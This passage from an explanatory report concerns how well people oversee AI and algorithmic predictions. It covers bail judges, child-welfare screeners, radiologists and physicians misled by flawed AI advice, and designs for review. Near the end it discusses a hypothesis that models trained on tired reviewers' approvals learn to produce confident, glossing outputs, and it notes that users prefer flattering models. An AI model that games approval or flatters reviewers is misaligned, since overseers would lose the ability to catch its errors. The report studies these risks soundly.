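| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have caught nearly as many serious cases as the doctors did, and sent home more of the patients who were not serious cases. A hospital that compared only accuracy might conclude that the doctors contributed nothing.

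The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts behind the score. In 44 pairs, the doctors admitted only one of the two patients, and only one had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44, the patient they admitted was the one who had the bad outcome. The doctors seem to have used information outside the score, since the facts in it were the same for both patients.

One possible explanation is that the doctors knew whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. The score omits this, and the patient's electronic record may omit it too, but a doctor can ask. If that explains the result, the doctors' extra information would fit in a single box on a form, and the hospital could add the box and run the test again. Only an advantage that remains after such additions suggests knowledge that is harder to write down.

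The result is also weak evidence of how useful the doctors' information is. That information separated the patients in about 4% of the pairs, partly because the doctors admitted almost everyone.

The method needs some adjustment for a language model that reads a patient's full notes, because no two sets of notes are the same. Alur and colleagues point out that one can instead pair cases for which a particular model makes the same prediction. This is a narrower test, since a doctor might pass it by reading the same notes more carefully than the model did. They also suggest training two predictors, one with the expert's judgement and one without, and comparing them on new cases.

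Meehl's formula could not account for a broken leg, even if somebody reported it, because it had no variable for one. A language model can interpret such a report as soon as someone types it in. An organisation can ask people to note their reasons when they disagree with the model, give the model those notes, and test whether the people's judgements still add anything to the model's. People must write the notes before the outcome, or the notes will reveal it.

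### What can make the test misleading

Poorly matched pairs can make an ordinary judge look perceptive. Suppose that in 60 of the council's 200 pairs the records were only roughly alike, and anyone could have seen from them which family was worse off. If the caseworker got 50 of those right, that leaves 74 correct out of the other 140. Chance would give 70, with a standard deviation of about 6, so the result is too close to chance to be evidence of special knowledge. In the hospital study, all the pairs matched exactly until the researchers tried to pair every patient, which produced 265 inexact matches among 1,808 pairs.

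An organisation often sees the outcomes of only some of its cases. Nobody learns whether a defendant jailed before trial would have missed a court date, or how a rejected rota would have worked. The cases with known outcomes are the ones people approved, so they are a biased sample.

The judgement may also change the outcome. If the council helps every family its caseworker rates as high risk, and the help works, those families come to no harm and the ratings look like mistakes. An excellent caseworker could then score below 100 out of 200. The opposite can happen too, when making the judgement causes the predicted outcome. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was probably spreading the disease himself,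 yet his predictions would have passed the test easily.

The hospital study has a milder form of this problem. It counted treatment as a bad outcome, so a patient whose bleeding would have stopped unaided might have been recorded as a bad outcome if admitted and treated, but as a good one if sent home. This would make even random admissions look informed. Alur and colleagues argue that the effect is limited because specialists, not the emergency doctors, decided on treatment, and because the data include patients who returned. The problem remains to some extent, since the specialists could treat only patients who were in the hospital.

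CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of recent research, points out that managers who override a recommended price also change the sales figures the pricing algorithm uses to update its recommendations. After a few months, the organisation is no longer comparing its managers with an independent model.

The test is less sensitive when people have already seen the model's answer. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. If a judge follows a recommendation despite having a different view, the data contain no record of that view or the knowledge behind it. For a clean test, people need to record their judgement before they see the model's.

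### Finding the cases where people add something

A person who adds nothing on average may still add a good deal in certain cases. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for them by sorting cases into groups that the available models cannot tell apart. Formally, a group *S* qualifies if, for every model *f* under consideration,

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ *α*

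where *α* is a small number. The covariance measures how far two things rise and fall together, so the condition means that within the group no model's predictions have much to do with the outcomes. If a person's judgements do track the outcomes there, the person is contributing something the models lack. A simple formula can then turn the judgement into a better prediction. The squared error falls, compared with any of the models, by at least 4 × Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)², apart from a small allowance of 2*α*.

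The researchers tried this on 500 chest X-rays, with eight leading models from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung. The radiologists and the models did about equally well overall. But all eight models answered "collapsed" for 148 of the patients, nearly 30%. The percentages in the paper imply that 106 of these patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106.

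The radiologist's opinion is more useful as evidence than as the final decision in these 148 cases. The radiologist was right about 107 of them, the models about 106, and another radiologist about only 97, so the results don't justify handing the cases over to the radiologist. But when this radiologist saw a collapse, the patient had one 79% of the time, compared with 49% when the radiologist saw none. Based on the models' unanimous answer alone, every patient had the same 72% chance of a collapse. A hospital could use the difference to decide whom to examine again first.

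The radiologists and the models saw only the X-ray, so the radiologists had no extra information about the patients. They noticed something in the image that the models of that time missed, but a newer model might find it. The correct answer was also defined as the majority view of five other radiologists, which may favour people with the same training.

A model can predict better than people and still lack information they have. In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded. An algorithm using 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the best group of human judges. The human guesses still contained information that the algorithm lacked. The algorithm received only a list of features, so a model that can look at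 the photographs themselves might capture that information too.

A related paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), turns the method into rules for when an algorithm should defer to an expert. It adds that an organisation can check directly whether people improve predictions within a group of cases, even where the theory's assumptions fail.

### Judges who overruled a bail algorithm

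The most thorough field study of overrides concerns bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; journal version 2025) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The judges were free to ignore it, and they overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

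By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, which gives the researchers an unusually clear standard. They compared the rate of such misconduct among the people each judge released with the expected rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. Fixing the share separates skill from leniency, so a judge who simply prefers to release more people will do no better or worse than the algorithm on this measure.

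The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Depending on how many of them would have misbehaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. To narrow this range, the researchers used the fact that a rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Lenient judges released most defendants with a given score, so their cases show how the people jailed by stricter judges would probably have behaved. The researchers extrapolated from these cases to estimate what would happen if every defendant with that score went free.

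On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants whose recorded facts were similar. They differed in how they used the rest of the information. The researchers built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians. Most judges did worse than this algorithm, as Goldberg's clinicians had, but the better judges beat it. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

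The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case in front of them. After hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer low-risk people. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the better judges did not do this.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others, so a court could not have identified them by seniority, though they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Public pressure does not seem to make judges better either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct changed little.

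These judges had little opportunity to find a broken leg. They usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked questions. Most of the information they had beyond the algorithm's inputs, such as a description of the charges, came from the report. It was also hard for them to learn from their decisions, because a judge never finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The study is strong evidence against letting everybody override an algorithm on the basis of a short report, but much weaker evidence about people who spend an hour with the person concerned.

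### Child-welfare screeners shown faulty scores

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a test in which staff had actual errors to find. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using administrative records about the family. Some of the inputs were wrongly recorded as zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions up to December 2017.

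Staff decisions followed the tool's scores more closely than before, so staff had started to use it, but they did not follow it blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30% of the rest. The visits that followed suggest they were right, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

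Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. There the tool marked some cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66% of all marked cases and 57% of those marked by mistake.

The staff could catch the errors because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well. The staff needed a source of information separate from the score and the habit of using it, but no mysterious tacit knowledge.

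The study measured decisions mainly against the score the tool would have given without the fault. It therefore shows that staff can make up for a tool that has lost some of its inputs, but it doesn't test whether they improve on one that works properly. The bail study addresses that question for judges. Most errors in the displayed scores were also small, so the striking results come from a minority of cases.

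### Overrides in business

Companies have a simpler measure of success than courts do, but the results look similar. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations made worse hires.

*Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* reports a randomised field experiment with a model that imitates how salespeople set prices for business customers. In most cases the model's prices brought higher profits than the salespeople's, mainly because the model was consistent. The salespeople did better with uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. If their advantage came from private information, it should be greatest with the clients they know best. The result suggests instead that they are better at working out what to do when past cases are a poor guide. Models built from past prices were weak in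 such cases, but a language model with broad general knowledge may not be.

Columbia Business School reports an analysis which estimated that centrally optimised prices would have earned up to 27% more profit than the prices local staff set at their discretion. The estimate depends on assumptions about how customers would have reacted, which could be wrong.

Some overrides reflect workload more than knowledge. In a study of seven sales campaigns at the fashion retailer Zara, reported by IESE Business School, most managers were more likely to override a pricing tool when it gave them too many recommendations to check. When Zara gave managers clearer feedback on the revenue from their decisions, those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more. The override rate is therefore poor evidence of whether people know something the model does not. Even a low rate may mean that people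 are approving recommendations without reading them.

### When people and AI work together

People who have useful information may still fail to combine it well with a model's. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Across 370 comparisons, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Martech Zone, a marketing website, gives the difference as 0.23 standard deviations.

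Popular accounts, including that one, sometimes misreport this as people and AI doing worse together than either does alone. If a doctor alone is right 70% of the time, a model alone 80% and the two together 75%, the combination is better than the doctor but worse than the model. Design Meets AI's *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox* describes this as the usual pattern in the meta-analysis. The combination improves accuracy at a hospital that would otherwise have only the doctor, but lowers it at one that is willing to use the model alone.

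The average also hides differences that matter for dividing up work. Combinations of people and AI tended to succeed where people were better than the AI, and in tasks that involved creating something, according to MIT Sloan's summary. A plausible reason is that people who know more than the model can also tell when to ignore it. Where the model is stronger, people have to recognise its rare mistakes, and they make the result worse each time they overrule a correct answer. They may also accept its wrong answers, a tendency known as automation bias.

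Giving people more information can change the result. Angelova and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient.

The meta-analysis is a poor guide to current language models because its search ended in June 2023, only months after they came into wide use. Models are much better now, which on its own would make it harder for people to add anything in the tasks it covered. But newer models also make different mistakes from people, so combining the two can help even when nobody has private information. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made from over 2,100 written case descriptions. Groups that included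 both were significantly more accurate than groups of only one, because their different errors partly cancelled out.

The doctors in that study had no information that the models lacked, since everyone worked from the same text. They contributed by disagreeing with the models in useful ways, and that benefit would have disappeared if they had just approved the models' answers. Written cases also leave out whatever a doctor would have noticed on seeing the patient, so doctors on a ward might add more than these figures suggest.

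## Arranging review so that people catch the model's errors

Reviewers can miss a model's mistake even when they have everything they need to spot it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

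This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. The size of the drop is a poor guide to everyday practice, because few hospitals would knowingly use a product that is wrong 30% of the time. But even the most experienced radiologists followed many of the wrong suggestions, so appointing a skilled reviewer is not enough to catch the model's errors.

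### Why capable reviewers miss errors

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to look for signs that it is right, which psychologists call anchoring. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless mole that an AI system wrongly labelled as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A language model's explanation of the label included the claim that the two halves of the mole did not match. Someone who reads this will probably look for a mismatch and may find one, because few moles are perfectly symmetrical.

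Such explanations also persuade people because they are well written. Xu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, with and without help from an AI system that classified ten of them correctly. Some people saw only the system's prediction and its confidence, while others also read a language model's explanation. Correct predictions raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on their own and by 13.4 points with the explanation, while wrong ones lowered it by 14.6 and 21.1 points. The explanations made people follow the system more often but didn't help them notice when it was wrong.

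Professionals use similar shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The second assumption is risky, since the project maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the agents' code that passed.

Reviewers also lose track of the work. Someone who lets an agent write a program for an hour has to work out from the result why each part is there, which they would have known if they had written it themselves. Researchers in aviation and other fields call this losing situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on and why. The agent records its reasoning and actions, but the record is dense and grows faster than anyone can read it. Mitchell and colleagues report that developers who feel distant from the code they review can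 struggle to find and fix even simple faults.

Good models also make review difficult because their errors are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research which found that people monitoring for a signal detect it less reliably as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct outputs in a row has learned that checking seldom finds anything. The effect may be larger or smaller for someone reading a contract than for someone watching a screen, but both have an incentive to skim.

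Some errors take a lot of work to find. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that the harder a system's output is to verify independently, the more people defer to it. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that a rota gives nobody six days in a row, but may need several phone calls to find out whether the staff will accept it.

Reviewers also skip checks for reasons other than bias. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who work with AI agents said that how carefully they checked depended on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some deliberately left low-priority work unchecked, which can be a sensible use of limited time. Other lapses went unnoticed at the time. An organisation that asks its reviewers how carefully they check will therefore hear about the deliberate omissions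 but miss some of the unnoticed ones.

### Training, experience and feedback

If people miss errors because they trust the model too much, teaching them about its weaknesses might help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

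Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the others, the difference on those three was about twice as large as the overall difference. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

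The trial shows that flawed AI advice can still mislead people after 20 hours of training. All these physicians had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice left them worse off than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training prevented an even larger loss.

Experience in the job seems to help more, though its effect is easily overstated. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, whereas 320 medical students relied on the AI more. But the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong predictions had few correct answers to spoil. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's university department, Columbia DBMI, presents expertise as a firewall, but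 this result is weak support for that. The radiologists reading mammograms were right far more often without AI, and wrong predictions greatly reduced the accuracy of even the most experienced.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, used an invented disease to test whether physicians notice that a model is misclassifying patients once they see who recovers. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time, 30 of whom an AI system had supposedly classified as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label.

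The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first label and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. Their own choices had produced misleading evidence. With those treatment rates, the share of patients who recover is about

- 0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20% ≈ 65% of those labelled highly sensitive
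- 0.56 × 70% + 0.44 × 20% ≈ 48% of those labelled less sensitive

A physician who remembers how many patients with each label recovered will conclude that the labels are right. To notice the error, the physician has to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often whichever label they had.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was zero. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively.

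These physicians had no medical knowledge to draw on, since neither the disease nor the drug existed, and nobody had told them whether the system was reliable. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been reasonable at first. They had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public whose labels were not described as the work of AI, so the effect may come from labels in general. Either way, an organisation should not rely on reviewers to notice a faulty model from the cases they happen to see. An analyst can combine the records of all the reviewers' patients and compare outcomes by label and treatment in a simple table, so that nobody has to remember past cases.

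### Who judges first

A popular remedy is cognitive forcing, which means making reviewers think for themselves. In its best-known form, they record a view before they see the AI's answer, so that it can't anchor them. Hospitals and airlines used related methods, such as checklists and a pause to consider another diagnosis, long before language models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a controlled experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in which 199 people tried several forms. When the AI was wrong, people were less likely to rely on it with cognitive forcing than with ordinary explanations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that stricter versions led to better decisions but were less pleasant to use.

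A more recent experiment with medical staff is less encouraging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They describe all the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Everyone read that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. Its actual accuracy over four successive sets of ten recordings was 90%, 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last set, the picture of the sound waves also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

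Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened, recorded an answer and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, final accuracy was 52% for those who recorded their own answer first and 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

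With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that 12.5-point gap is only about 1.7 standard errors. Chance could easily produce a gap that size, so it does not prove that recording an answer first does harm. But there is no sign of the expected benefit.

The participants' first answers help to explain why. Their accuracy before seeing the AI's answer did not decline significantly over the experiment, and in the later blocks it was higher than their accuracy after seeing it, so they were giving up correct answers. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the system. Only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes.

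Real faults may be smaller or come and go, and doctors normally have the patient in front of them. The experiment also always put good performance before bad, so tiredness could have played a part. Even so, it shows a weakness in this form of cognitive forcing, which protects the first answer from the AI's influence but not the final one.

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's prediction. Participants judged each photograph twice. Some judged it alone and then with the prediction, while others saw the prediction at once and then reconsidered with it hidden. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. Physicians who judged alone first were 2 percentage points less accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 points less accurate to 5 points more accurate.

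Accounts of the study nonetheless give a stronger impression. Columbia DBMI writes that clinicians became noticeably more likely to defer when they saw the AI's suggestion first. This claim rests on the preprint's share of "deferential" participants, those who got no case right when the AI was wrong. Among physicians who read a language model's explanations, that share was 12 percentage points higher when the AI came first, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience. But the confidence interval runs from 4 points lower to 29 points higher. The measure is also crude, because each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions, and the task was so hard that most physicians who ignored the AI completely would have missed those cases anyway.

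The evidence that judging first improves the final decision is therefore weaker than the method's popularity suggests. Judging first is more useful if the organisation keeps both the reviewer's first answer and the model's. When the two differ, a second person can look at the case without knowing which answer came from whom. In the heart-sound experiment, this would have kept good answers from being lost. None of these experiments tested such a procedure, and a reviewer who does the whole task first saves no time by having the model. An organisation could reserve the procedure for a random sample and for cases where a mistake would be serious. The recorded judgements would also provide data for testing whether the reviewer knows something that the model's answers don't reflect.

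### What the reviewer sees

Developers often add explanations hoping that reviewers will spot faulty reasoning, but the results are poor. *From model failure to system harm* summarises a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

The format of an explanation may affect how people feel about it more than how well they decide. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 doctors diagnose lung disease with explanations in the form of decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. Decision trees took the least mental effort, flowcharts took the most time, and doctors trusted highlighted text most. Accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, but it averaged above 95% even with the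 less reliable AI, so no format had much room to improve it. A company that chooses its review screen by asking staff which one they trust could easily pick one that doesn't help them catch more errors.

Leaving out explanations is not clearly better. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the dermatology study, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, their advantage over clinicians given language-model explanations was 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

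A warning about the particular case looks more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the trial with partly wrong advice, tested one in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also received a nudge, a prompt that steers people's attention without restricting their choices. It showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a score with a green, amber or red light. Each score was the average of scores from three language models from different families. The physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

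The coloured light steered the physicians' attention and also showed them how three other models rated the advice, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the alert from the benefit of the second opinion. The general accuracy figure may have contributed nothing. Another limit is that the researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than ChatGPT's genuine mistakes. The other models might make those mistakes too, just as the eight chest X-ray models sometimes all made the same mistake. An organisation that wants to copy the lights should first check how often they turn red for its own model's real errors.

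*From model failure to system harm* mentions another option, which is to withhold some of the AI's recommendations so that people have to decide those cases themselves. This prevents anchoring there, but it helps only if the system withholds the recommendations most likely to be wrong.

Reviewers also need something to compare the output with. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County corrected many faulty scores because they had heard the call and could open the family's records. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary of a file has nothing to check it against. For a legal draft, the relevant clause of the original contract could appear beside the model's account of it. This would make checking quicker, and the finding that people defer more when checking is hard suggests that reviewers would also check more often.

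### How much to review at once

Organisations usually supervise AI agents closely. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 86 deployed systems found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

When an agent asks permission for every command, users keep approving requests without paying much attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They suggest that an agent should finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes together. A developer can then see, for example, that the agent has renamed a function in one file but not in another, which would be hard to notice from separate requests.

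Batch review is unsuitable for irreversible actions, such as sending a payment or deleting records, because it would come too late. For these, Mitchell and colleagues propose that the agent stop for explicit confirmation, perhaps offering several options instead of one to accept or reject. They also want programs to check beforehand whatever requires no judgement, so that the reviewer can concentrate on the rest. This division of work is sensible, but it rests more on reasoning than on experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, which leaves little evidence about how people supervise software agents in ordinary work.

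### Which cases to send to a person

Having a person review everything sounds safest, but reviewers also turn correct outputs into wrong ones. Let *e* be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, which is the share of those errors that reviewers detect and correct, and *w* the share of correct outputs that they spoil. Review then changes accuracy by

*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *w*

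Suppose that reviewers catch 60% of errors and spoil 5% of correct outputs. If the model is wrong 15% of the time, review raises accuracy by 0.15 × 0.6 − 0.85 × 0.05, or almost 5 percentage points. If the model improves until it is wrong only 5% of the time, the same reviewers lower accuracy by nearly 2 points. They break even when the model is wrong about 7.7% of the time. In practice both rates would change as well, because people who trust a good model more will catch fewer errors and spoil fewer correct outputs. The first block of the heart-sound experiment illustrates the danger that people will lower a good model's accuracy, since the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants who used it were right 81% of the time.

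It therefore makes sense to send people the cases the model is most likely to get wrong. Suppose a hospital group's model produces 1,000 rotas, 100 of them bad, and planners have time to check 300 and catch 60% of the bad ones they see. A random 300 would contain about 30 bad rotas, of which the planners would correct about 18. If they instead used the model's uncertainty, or disagreement between models, to choose 300 that contained 80 bad rotas, they would correct about 48.

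How well a system identifies its doubtful cases can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. One needed people to review 39.2% of its cases to reach 76% reliability, while the other needed 29.6%. An organisation choosing between systems should compare how much review each needs, since the cost of a third more review could easily exceed the savings from a slightly lower price.

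Flagging cases by a model's uncertainty misses the errors it makes with high confidence. Xu and colleagues observed that their AI tended to outperform people when signs of disease were faint, and to perform poorly on unusual symptoms or unexpected features in a photograph. Reviewers can use these patterns to write escalation rules, such as always sending a person the kinds of cases the model has rarely been given. They can also check a small random sample of unflagged cases to find what the rules miss.

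### Time and workload

None of these arrangements works if reviewers have no time to think. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a study in which time pressure made the errors people adopted from a machine more severe, but not more frequent. Adding a compulsory question while keeping an impossible deadline may therefore leave less time for the cases that matter most. Experienced reviewers may also learn to answer the question with meaningless text.

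The same work argues that as models make code take less effort to produce, checking takes up a larger share of the job unless it becomes easier too. A manager who counts only the changes that agents produce will overlook how many are waiting for approval. Too heavy a review load can also lead to more overrides rather than more approvals, as it mostly did at Zara.

The obvious remedy is to send reviewers only as many outputs as they can review properly, and let the rest wait or go through unreviewed by explicit decision. This is unpopular because it gives up some of the speed the organisation bought the model for. But approving outputs without reading them gives up the protection of review, while making it look as though somebody had checked.

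### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's inventory

Mitchell and colleagues collect measures of this kind from research on automation, psychology and interface design. They did not test any of the measures, and much of the research they draw on concerns older technology. The table lists their six categories alongside the evidence.

| Category | What they propose | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record a view first, choose when to see the AI's answer, or say what evidence would change their mind. The agent stops before consequential steps. | Mixed for recording a view first. The questions and stops lack a comparable trial with AI agents. |
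| Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do without approval, review in batches, automatic checks beforehand, and screens that direct attention | One promising trial of case-by-case warnings. The rest is plausible but mostly untested for agents. |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and rates of disagreement, re-examining past decisions, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them | Planted errors measure the catch rate directly. Review times and disagreement are indirect signs. |
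| New forms of monitoring | Tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as they tire | Untested. Mitchell and colleagues introduce both as their own proposals. |
| Training and exercises | Practice in doing the task without AI, in reading its output critically, and in noticing one's own fatigue | Training on AI did not prevent automation bias in physicians. Practice without AI serves mainly to preserve skill. |
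| Workload and scheduling | Compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work | Follows from research on fatigue and attention. |
| Role design | Reviewers who know the subject, do not benefit from approval, and have no targets for volume | Experience reduces errors but does not remove them. The effect of incentives on reviewers of AI agents is largely untested. |

(The new forms of monitoring have their own row because they have no earlier research behind them in this form.)

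Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that quick approvals count against them can also leave the document open while they do something else, which improves the measure without improving the review.

### Objections to redesigning review

Some people think the problem will pass, since users learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete and may do the same with agents. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users evaluate the results a search engine returns, but to authorise an agent's actions they have to follow a plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Part of their evidence is weak because it consists of users' own reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing. The physician experiments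 are better evidence that the problem exists today, but they covered a few dozen cases at most and can't show what people would learn in a year. The physicians who failed to learn from 60 outcomes give some reason to doubt that users will adapt.

Another view is that better tools will solve the problem by providing clearer explanations, fuller records and more transparent reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since batch review and stops before risky actions are tools. But they argue that explanations can be wrong or can anchor the reader, and that no screen makes up for a six-hour session or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. The experiments with explanations support their argument, though the trial with coloured lights supports the case for better tools, because a fairly simple one made a measurable difference.

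Mitchell and colleagues reject the most far-reaching objection, that oversight will become unnecessary as developers align models more closely with what people want. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that even a well-behaved agent will sometimes fail because its users have conflicting needs. They also see a risk in training, because developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a model did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and plans that gloss over difficulties, making the next reviewer's job harder.

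This feedback loop is a hypothesis. Research has shown that users prefer models that flatter them, but not that approvals from tired reviewers have made any deployed agent harder to oversee. Still, a company that trains a model on its staff's approvals can guard against the loop with little effort. It can have someone else re-examine a sample of the approved work, and leave out of the training data any approvals from periods when reviewers were missing too many errors.

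## Checking that human oversight works and what the law requires of it

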